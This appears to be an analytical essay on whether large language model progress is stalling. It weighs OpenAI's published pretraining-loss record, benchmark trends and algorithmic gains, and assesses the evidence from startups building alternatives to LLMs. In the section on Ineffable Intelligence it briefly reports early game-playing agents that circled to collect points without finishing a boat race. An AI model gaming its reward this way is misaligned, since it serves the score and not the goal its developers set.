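LLMs can keep improving on benchmarks even when their pretraining loss stops falling. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 was far more capable, largely because of reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1. According to Epoch AI, the best models that don't reason at length gained about 6 points a year on this index, so the 18-point gap equals about three years of progress for those models.

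Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching gain in usefulness. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, accepts a change to a program if it passes the tests. In March 2026, the evaluator METR reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by recent AI agents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) warns that scores can exaggerate what a customer gets per dollar, because much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

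### The slowdown debate of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end. He compared training data to fossil fuel, saying that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

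OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far, and developers paid 30 times as much per token of input as they did for GPT-4o. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, nine points above GPT-4o and higher than any earlier model that didn't reason at length. But OpenAI's own reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and o3, released within seven weeks of GPT-4.5, scored higher than both. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that summer.

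Loss figures that OpenAI published later suggest that pretraining had not stalled with GPT-4.5, although many people at the time thought it had. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. GPT-4.5 was very good at predicting text for its time, but it was expensive, and reinforcement learning had turned out to be a cheaper way to get higher scores.

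Progress on benchmarks sped up during the debate. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% that October. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since then. The exception is WeirdML V2, a coding test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

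Sutskever later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said it had given way to a new age of research, "just with big computers", according to an article in Transformer. The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders had almost no loss figures to argue about until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record. OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they help competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only use intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. He wants labs to agree on common limits based on loss and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough.

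OpenAI tested base models, which have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The losses are lower than those in the table above because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

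OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. This is hard to interpret because the scaling law predicts loss, not abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

Don't Worry About the Vase finds that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. It was much lower by GPT-6.2, and lower still for an unreleased OpenAI model.

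METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plotted the 13 models' losses by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excluded the unreleased model. The best-fitting breakpoint was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years.

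The factor of seven is much less certain than the change of direction. METR's estimates range from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit has two slopes and a movable breakpoint but uses only thirteen models. The first line also averages over very uneven progress, since the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 and the next three years lowered it only a little more.

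The measurement is also flawed, because loss per token depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose two models find a line of code equally predictable, with a total loss of 3.6. One divides the line into four tokens and averages 0.9 per token, while the other divides it into three and averages 1.2. OpenAI changed to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If it doesn't, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides some progress, and the acceleration in 2026 was smaller than it looks.

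The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, partly because recent models train on more code. A test on code would therefore make them look better than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that 19 open models' losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly. Which of these he used made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because the open models may have been trained on a different mixture of data from OpenAI's. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

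Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, and it adds some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the two curves directly.

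### What made the loss fall faster

If compute had kept growing at a steady rate, the loss should have fallen more slowly each year. Something else must have changed, and the scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much. The estimate uses effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the training method's efficiency. A lab can double effective compute by buying twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many operations.

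Suppose the loss on OpenAI's test fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The result depends on E, the loss that no amount of training could remove, which nobody knows for this code. If the reducible part halves with every hundredfold increase in effective compute, as in the 2022 formula, the increase required is:

| Assumed E | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
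| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 11-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 30-fold |

The exponents come from ordinary text and may not suit code, so these numbers are only a guide. A 4- to 30-fold increase in nine months would be very fast but not unbelievable.

Better algorithms could supply some of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty, which makes it possible to compare old and new models that never took the same test. The paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, algorithms would contribute a factor of 3.8 in nine months, which is nearly enough if E is 0.3 but well short if E is 0.5 or 0.6.

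OpenAI may also have been catching up. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points out that the break coincides with Spud, a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and use chips it already had. Two years of sixfold annual progress would multiply to a factor of 36, enough to account for even the last row of the table.

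This seems to me the most likely explanation, though gw offers it only as the default. It also makes the acceleration less useful for forecasting, because a lab can catch up only once. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again, and an outsider could easily mistake that for a new stall.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter without knowing how much compute each model took. Raschka thinks the record shows that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see the same graph with compute in place of dates. The meaning of the flat years also depends on compute. If OpenAI used no more compute to pretrain GPT-5.2 than GPT-4, a flat loss would mean that its methods had barely improved, not that the scaling law had failed, whereas if it used 20 times as much, the flat loss would be a severe stall.

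Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than the largest model in the first table took. Outsiders had usually overestimated this compute, so they had also given chips too much of the credit. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

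### Why scores didn't speed up too

Benchmark scores did not also accelerate in February 2026, though they should have if loss measures intelligence as directly as Pachocki suggests. METR found no change in trend at that time in Epoch AI's index or its own. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 seven months later, a gain of about 13 points a year, which is no faster than the trend for reasoning models.

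In a research note on December 5, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to plan, check their work and start again. Getting better at this can raise scores without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way from 2024 to 2025, while more of the improvement in 2026 may have come from pretraining. Scores could then rise steadily even as the sources of improvement changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than its full reports.

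Results from individual labs fit the idea that reinforcement learning alone can make scores rise faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have accelerated once, so the later acceleration may be the same change reaching Anthropic about a year later rather than a second acceleration of the whole field. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on the index but barely changed their loss.

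Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if pretraining stopped improving. He fitted a formula that predicts an open reasoning model's score from its base model's loss and its release date. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

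A complete stall in pretraining might therefore halve the rate at which LLMs improve. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. The result also comes from a period when pretraining was still improving, and reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains if labs applied it to the same base model for years.

### How a stall can mislead

Tests that have become too easy are the most common cause of false alarms about diminishing returns. Going from 96% to 98% on a benchmark halves a model's errors, just as going from 50% to 75% does, but the improvement looks tiny on a graph. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still score only 98%. Indexes that combine many benchmarks postpone this problem, but only as long as people keep writing harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty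 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

When a lab moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss stays flat even if pretraining works as well as ever. A lab with new chips can use them to train a larger base model or to do more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it will choose reinforcement learning if that gives more improvement per dollar. This is probably part of what happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

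A lab may also accept a higher loss to save money on running the model. In the first table, the 100-billion-parameter model has a loss of 1.91. A model a tenth of that size, trained on ten times as much data, would take the same compute to train and have a loss of 1.93. Judged by loss alone, the lab would seem to have wasted 40% of its compute, but the smaller model would cost about a tenth as much to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading labs train on up to 100 times as much data as the formula recommends for a model's size, because running the models for reinforcement learning and for customers costs so much.

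A shortage of data would slow pretraining more seriously. Suppose a lab has only 2 trillion tokens and wants to improve on the same 100-billion-parameter model. With 100 times the compute, it can train a network of 10 trillion parameters, which lowers the reducible loss from 0.22 to 0.16. If it had enough data to grow the network and the dataset together, the loss would fall to 0.11. With only 2 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a reducible loss of 0.15, because the data term doesn't shrink as the network grows.

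Sutskever had this shortage of human text in mind in 2024. Repeating the same text helps less with every pass. Labs have made heavy use of model-generated (synthetic) data since 2024, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace human text. They have no particular reason to expect a shortage to stop progress, though they consider the question crucial.

If chips ran short, compute would stop growing and the loss would stop falling. The loss would still lie on the predicted curve, so this would not be a stall in the sense used here, although it would look exactly like one on a graph of loss over time.

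Outsiders also see only what labs choose to publish. OpenAI's graph includes an unreleased model that is clearly better at prediction than GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had shown only released models, progress would have seemed slower than it was. Pachocki's proposal could make this worse, because a lab that had agreed to stay above a certain loss would stop there on purpose or find a way to report a worse loss than its model has. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the latter, a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it can be as capable as any other model.

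### Why a stall wouldn't reveal a rival

OpenAI's graph can show that LLMs are slowing down, but a rival that didn't predict text would never appear on it.

A slowdown in pretraining is only weak evidence that someone has already built a rival. LLMs could run short of data even if every alternative had failed. A rival could also pull ahead while pretraining was going well, as transformers did while LSTMs were still improving. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining stalls in 30% of worlds where a shift is under way and in 25% of worlds where none is. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so an observer who gave a shift a 10% probability should raise it only to about 12%.

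The rapid fall in loss during 2026 is equally weak evidence in the other direction. It shows that large language models are still improving, so anyone who expected a rival to win because LLMs had stalled should be less confident. Someone who expects, as Byrnes does, that a small group will find a much better algorithm while LLMs continue to improve has almost no reason to change their mind.

According to Alexander, a stall would finally push the leading labs to try other approaches, so the probability of a shift over the next few years could rise by more than those two points. The effect would also depend on what caused the stall. A shortage of human text would favour systems that need less of it, such as Silver's. A shortage of chips would hurt LLMs and most of their rivals, but would do little harm to a system that needed only a few chips to train.

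### When better algorithms do most of the work

If Kaplan is right that algorithms account for most of the progress, then LLMs have stayed ahead largely because of new ideas, and "scaling versus new ideas" no longer describes their competition with other kinds of AI well. New ideas appear every few months, so a new idea alone is not a sign of a shift.

Much of this progress comes from better data, which estimates of algorithmic progress usually include. Patel and Han measured the gains from data and from training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on many combinations of the two. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.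 OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, had only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, while later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to choose the most useful pages.

Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year is much higher, partly because it is based on finished models and so includes gains from better reinforcement learning. Patel and Han's largest runs took only 10¹⁹ operations, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less for bigger models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Tests on small models don't measure that benefit.

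Some gains belong to both scale and ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A lab that adopts the design and moves from the smaller size to the larger one gains a factor of 400,000 in effective compute. How much of that comes from the new idea depends on the order of the steps:

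| Order | Credit to the new design | Credit to more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design, then scale up | 1.1-fold | about 364,000-fold |
| Scale up, then change the design | 4-fold | 100,000-fold |

Both rows describe the same two models, so we can't determine which division is correct by measuring those models. Davidson thinks the problem is small in practice if labs measure their progress every few months, because compute doesn't grow much in that time. It is larger for outsiders who compare models several years apart.

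The cause of an efficiency gain is a more useful sign of a rival to large language models than the size of the gain. A learning rule that let a model keep improving from a few experiences would matter more than better data filters or more stable training, even if its first version were only twice as efficient.

LLMs may find such a rule themselves. Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, as AI-generated results recently did in mathematics. Most of them would probably make LLMs cheaper or better. But there is no reason for an automated researcher to stick to text prediction, and a lab that already owned the chips could test a very different method within weeks. OpenAI's published loss might then stop falling because the company had moved its best researchers and most of its compute to a method that the graph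 doesn't measure.

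## Results from companies pursuing alternatives

In 2026, investors put about $5 billion into startups looking for alternatives to LLMs. These companies could make progress that never appears in a record like OpenAI's loss graph, so their results are an obvious place to look for a rival. But their announcements vary enormously in how much evidence they provide, and some show only that a famous founder can persuade people.

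### What each kind of evidence rules out

Suppose a startup announces a system that solves falling-block puzzles for a hundredth of an LLM's price. Six kinds of evidence could support it. They form a rough ladder, with the weakest at the top of this table:

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No informed person takes the idea seriously | Investors are betting on a long shot |
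| Company demonstration | The system doesn't exist or never works | The company chose an easy task, a weak competitor or its best run |
| Outside test | The company made a mistake or tuned the system to puzzles it could see | The result depends on a hidden ingredient, such as training puzzles from an LLM |
| Replication | The result came from a hidden ingredient or one lucky training run | The advantage exists only in small systems |
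| Gains that hold as the system grows | The advantage shrinks with size | The method runs badly on existing chips or is hard to use |
| Adoption by competitors | The method has serious practical problems | The method improves LLMs and doesn't replace them |

In an outside test, other people run the company's system on new puzzles. A replication is much harder to pass by accident, because they have to build the system themselves from a published description.

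Funding is weak evidence because investors can profit from backing companies that will probably fail. Flourish, a brain-inspired startup, has a valuation of $2.5 billion. If success would make it worth $500 billion and failure would make it worthless, a 0.5% chance of success would justify that valuation, before accounting for the years investors might wait for a return.

Several funding rounds may also reflect the judgment of the same few people. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October at four times its January valuation, despite having no product. The company wants to train AI with less data and compute. Lux Capital and Alphabet's investment arm GV backed both Flapping Airplanes and Flourish, and one of Flourish's founders is a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains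 to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

In the two clearest past shifts, research results came before commercial investment. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, won a public image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google bought its creators' tiny company a few months later. The research paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it within about a year.

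A demonstration is better evidence than funding, but it needs to be compared with what a large language model can do. Unreasonable Labs, the neurosymbolic startup, says an engineer asked its platform for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that the platform proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing, which worked. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got files for a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration didn't require a new kind of AI.

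### Flourish

Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. The company raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish is looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and wants a system that runs on about 50 watts.

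It plans to start with anatomy, using electron microscopes in its own laboratory to study cortical columns, small repeating groups of neurons that probably play a key role in how the brain processes information. Byrnes also thinks the core of intelligence is mainly in the cortex, so an algorithm found there could be close to what he means by brain-like AGI.

Getting from anatomy to an algorithm may take a long time. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how the connections change as an animal learns. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, or by the middle of 2031.

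In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices and is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker. It is also developing a memory system that should reduce the data needed for training. Either could sell well even if Flourish never found the core algorithm, so its first successful product may be weak evidence for its main bet. Flapping Airplanes has a similar side project, its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Getting 10% more work from each chip would be valuable, but it would help LLMs too.

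### The Thousand Brains Project and Numenta

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, has pursued a theory of cortical columns for two decades, mostly at Numenta, a company he co-founded. Nellis reports in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model* that the company hopes to build intelligent machines that need less energy and data. In January 2025 the work split in two. Numenta now applies its neuroscience to deep learning, while the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit with seven full-time staff, is trying to build "an entirely new form of AI", as Hawkins put it in a Business Wire announcement. Success at Numenta could therefore strengthen LLMs, so only success at the much smaller nonprofit would clearly favour a rival.

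Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe their approach in *The Thousand Brains Project* as both an alternative and a complement to deep learning. Their first system, Monty, learns an object by moving a small sensor over it, as a person might explore a mug with a fingertip. At each stop, Monty records the sensor's position, the direction and curvature of the surface, and the colour. It combines these points into a 3D model of the object.

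To recognise an object, Monty keeps a long list of guesses, each naming an object, its orientation and the sensor's position on it. A guess gains evidence when the next sensor reading matches its prediction and loses evidence when the sensed shape doesn't match. If the leading guesses are a mug and a soup can, Monty can move the sensor to where the mug's handle should be.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. After learning each object from 14 angles, Monty identified 98.6% of objects in familiar orientations and 93.0% in random new ones. Its estimates of the new orientations were typically off by only 4.5 degrees. It still identified 73.1% when the objects were in new orientations, the sensor data was noisy and everything was the same shade of blue.

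Their baseline was a vision transformer (a transformer that processes images) that its developers had pretrained on 14 million images. Leadholm and colleagues trained it further on 1,078 images, showing 14 views of each of the 77 objects, and tested it on five new orientations of each object. They limited Monty's movements in this comparison so that the two systems had similar data. They conclude that Monty compares favourably with deep learning in how fast it learns and how much compute it uses.

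Neither system had a compute limit. Leadholm and colleagues counted the operations each one used, and the transformer's total depends almost entirely on whether it includes pretraining:

| Training of the vision transformer | Images × passes | Images processed |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the 77 objects | 1,078 × 25 | 27,000 |
| Training from random parameters | 1,078 × 75 | 81,000 |
| Pretraining | 14 million × 90 | 1.26 billion |

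Including pretraining multiplies the pretrained model's training compute by about 47,000. As with NVARC, a comparison of learning methods should count this compute. It should also take into account that pretraining had taught the model to recognise about 21,000 categories, while Monty knew 77 objects.

A version that started from random parameters avoided this problem, but it was a weak baseline because vision transformers usually do badly when they train on only a thousand images. Developers normally compensate by adding altered copies of the images, but Leadholm and colleagues ruled this out to keep the data equal.

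A robotics program would be a tougher comparison for Monty than the transformer. Leadholm and colleagues liken Monty's list of guesses to a particle filter, a method robots use to work out where they are on a map, and say their work most closely resembles earlier robotics research. Monty's designers also built in 3D coordinates, so Monty can calculate an unfamiliar orientation directly, while the transformer has to learn from examples how turning an object changes its image.

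The project's own team ran the test, but the code is public and an outside group could easily check the result. A test that went beyond household objects would be more informative. Hawkins's theory holds that the brain also represents abstract subjects such as mathematics in coordinate systems like those it uses for mugs. If Monty learned some algebra that way, it would be a much more plausible future rival to LLMs.

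Progress since then has been steady but modest. *2025/12*, Hawkins's post on the project's forum (jhawkins, 2025), listed expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities as the goals for 2026. According to *2026/04* (vclay, 2026), in the first quarter the team merged 197 changes to Monty's code, got a prototype working in a physics simulator and improved how Monty models objects made of other objects.

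The Astera Institute, a nonprofit where Byrnes works, also has a neuroscience programme. Its early results should be discoveries about brains, so a lack of benchmark scores would be weak evidence against it. The sign to look for is an explanation of how the cortex learns that is precise enough for someone else to program.

### Pathway's low-cost puzzle solver

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that Pathway's BDH-CQ, the later version of the Dragon Hatchling, costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

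BDH-CQ reads a puzzle's examples one after another and updates a memory while its parameters stay fixed. It then revises an internal state several times and writes out only the answer. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that developers had in effect glued written reasoning onto transformers, which are badly suited to learning from experience over time.

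The design has a real advantage over TRM, because it can attempt a new puzzle without retraining. The claim about cost is less solid.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | What the cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ, headline figure | 29.5% | $0.0007 | Chip time |
| BDH-CQ, another figure for the same score | 29.5% | $0.0027 | Not explained |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning, July 2026 | 34.2% | $0.040 | OpenAI's price |
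| The same after a price cut | 34.2% | $0.008 | OpenAI's price |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | $0.0017 | Chip time, including training |

Pathway calculated its headline cost from 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour. OpenAI's price for Luna also has to cover idle chips, staff and any profit, and Luna can write code and answer questions on nearly any subject. The 11-fold difference therefore does not measure a difference in compute. It was 57-fold until July 30, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and neither model changed.

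*BDH-CQ* gives the higher figure later, in a comparison of effort settings. If that figure is correct, BDH-CQ is only three times cheaper than Luna. At the average rate of decline Epoch AI found in AI prices, ordinary progress would produce an 11-fold saving in about eleven months and a threefold saving in about five.

Vakde's transformer would have been a harder baseline, although it has to be trained again for every new set of puzzles. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that two more expensive models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 97% to 98% for $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle. A nearly free system that is wrong 70% of the time would be of little use to someone who needs correct answers.

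Pathway ran the original test. Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University then got the same score in what the paper calls an independent audit, but they also co-wrote the paper. They also used the public puzzles, which anyone has been able to download since 2019. Their audit makes a scoring error less likely, but it isn't a true outside test.

An outside group couldn't rebuild BDH-CQ from the paper, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The training data include private puzzles and ARC-Heavy, a public collection that researchers generated with the help of LLMs. The data also include the ConceptARC puzzles, so the paper's reported score of about 60% on ConceptARC is poor evidence of how BDH-CQ handles unfamiliar concepts.

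The paper also reports many tests that BDH-CQ failed. Some resemble the falling-block puzzle. When a shape rested on one other object, BDH-CQ solved 80% of the puzzles, but with a chain of eight objects it solved 27.5%. In another set, the number of markers in the grid showed how far down something should move. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 puzzles when an example had shown the same distance and none of 120 when the distance was new. A person who saw shapes move two cells for two markers and four cells for four would easily work out what to do with three.

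BDH-CQ also struggled to choose between rules. It solved all 40 puzzles in which a marker varied but made no difference, and 57% of those in which the marker determined which of two rules applied. Conditional rules like these are common in ARC-AGI-2, which Pathway has named as its next target.

The paper says that in early experiments, models with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters followed scaling laws like the transformer's, but it gives no data from those experiments. Even if that is right, similar scaling would only preserve whatever advantage BDH-CQ has at small sizes, whereas the transformer's lead over LSTMs grew as models got larger.

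### AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's startup, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 with no plans to generate revenue. It aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions, including abstract ones such as launching a product in a new market. The best evidence for its approach is the robot model V-JEPA 2, but Meta built it before AMI existed.

Big companies are also building world models, but the shared name makes interest in LeCun's method look greater than it is. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes, but it predicts pixels, which LeCun thinks a world model should avoid. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

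LLMs may also form world models without being designed to. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed an internal picture of a board it had never seen. In a later test, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but their internal map contained impossible streets. A demonstration that AMI's approach is necessary would have to include a task that an LLM fails because of such a flawed map.

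David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 to build AI that learns without human data. Transformer expects the company to have no product for quite some time. AlphaZero shows that the approach can work extremely well in games, where the rules define winning. Outside games, the developer has to define success, which is hard even in simple cases. Early OpenAI agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A superhuman game player from Ineffable would therefore add little to what AlphaZero has already shown.

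| Venture | Money raised | Aim | Strongest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | $500 million, June 2026 | The brain's core algorithm | Funding |
| Thousand Brains Project | Nonprofit | AI that learns through movement | Demonstration with public code |
| Astera | Nonprofit | Neuroscience research | Funding |
| Pathway | Not given | Continual learning, reasoning without words | Demonstration, repeated by co-authors |
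| AMI Labs | About $1 billion, March 2026 | World models | Funding, plus LeCun's work at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion, April 2026 | Learning from experience alone | Funding, plus Silver's work at DeepMind |

The best-funded ventures have published the least, partly because they are new. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system needs only about ten chips, a team the size of the Thousand Brains Project could afford to train one, so funding may be a poor guide to which ventures will succeed.

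### Comparisons with a 20-watt brain

Flourish says a server-grade graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. That figure seems to come from comparing the brain's 20 watts with the roughly 600 watts of one chip. Flourish hopes to cut this energy use by more than a factor of ten, which fits its target of 50 watts.

Power alone doesn't measure efficiency, because it leaves out how much work gets done. A developer has already run a small LLM on a $10 microcontroller, according to a TechRadar headline, and such chips typically use far less than 50 watts. BDH-CQ uses about 600 joules per puzzle, running for 0.85 seconds on a 700-watt chip. A person's brain uses about 1,200 joules in a minute spent on the same puzzle. By this measure BDH-CQ is already about twice as efficient as the brain, although the person is far more likely to get the answer right.

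A worse mistake is to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a brain uses to think. The table assumes a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 700-watt chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and leaves out cooling.

| Activity | Energy |
|---|---|
| A brain thinking for an hour | 0.02 kWh |
| A brain from birth to age 18 | 3,200 kWh |
| Training a large LLM | 49 million kWh |
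| The same training, shared among 10 million users | 5 kWh each |

Comparing the energy used by the training run with that used in an hour of thought makes the brain look 2.4 billion times as efficient. Counting the brain's 18 years of learning lowers the ratio to about 15,000. Millions of people can use copies of one trained model, so the training energy per user can be far less than one person's brain uses while growing up. All of these figures are correct, so a company can choose the one that supports its case. If Flourish builds its 50-watt system, its energy use should be compared with that of an LLM from the same month doing the same tasks equally well, with training counted for both or for neither.

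### What would count as a rapid result

Flourish has little reason to publish anything impressive yet. It may need years of microscopy before it trains an interesting model, and it could keep an early success secret. At least one startup in this field won't say what it is working on. A breakthrough might also come from an established lab, since DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

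A result would be surprisingly early if it arrived by the end of 2028, halfway through Flourish's five years. Launching a continually learning model on a phone wouldn't count, because the company already plans to do that soon. It would have to show that the core algorithm works:

- The system learns from its own experience, without a pretrained LLM or training data written by one.
- It matches the LLMs of the same month on several kinds of task that outsiders chose after its training had ended.
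- It uses at most a tenth of their energy, including training.
- The energy saving holds at three or more sizes.
- An outside group builds its own version and gets similar results.

AMI and Ineffable have less definite timetables, so two years after their funding is a reasonable deadline for a surprising result. For AMI, that could be a robot that completes hour-long household tasks in unfamiliar homes by March 2028. For Ineffable, it could be an agent that learns to write useful programs by April 2028 without ever training on human text or code. Outsiders would need to test both systems.

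An early success should change an observer's estimate much more than years without one. For illustration, suppose an observer gives Flourish's approach a 10% chance of being right. Suppose also that the chance of a result that meets all five conditions by the end of 2028 is 15% if the approach is right and 1% if it is wrong. Such a result would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 63%, while the lack of one would lower it only to about 9%.

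The lack of such a result should count for more by June 2031. If the right approach would have a 60% chance of producing one by then, and a wrong approach a 2% chance, still having no result would lower the original 10% probability to about 4%. The founders may have announced a new date by then, but the original date is still the fair test of their forecast.
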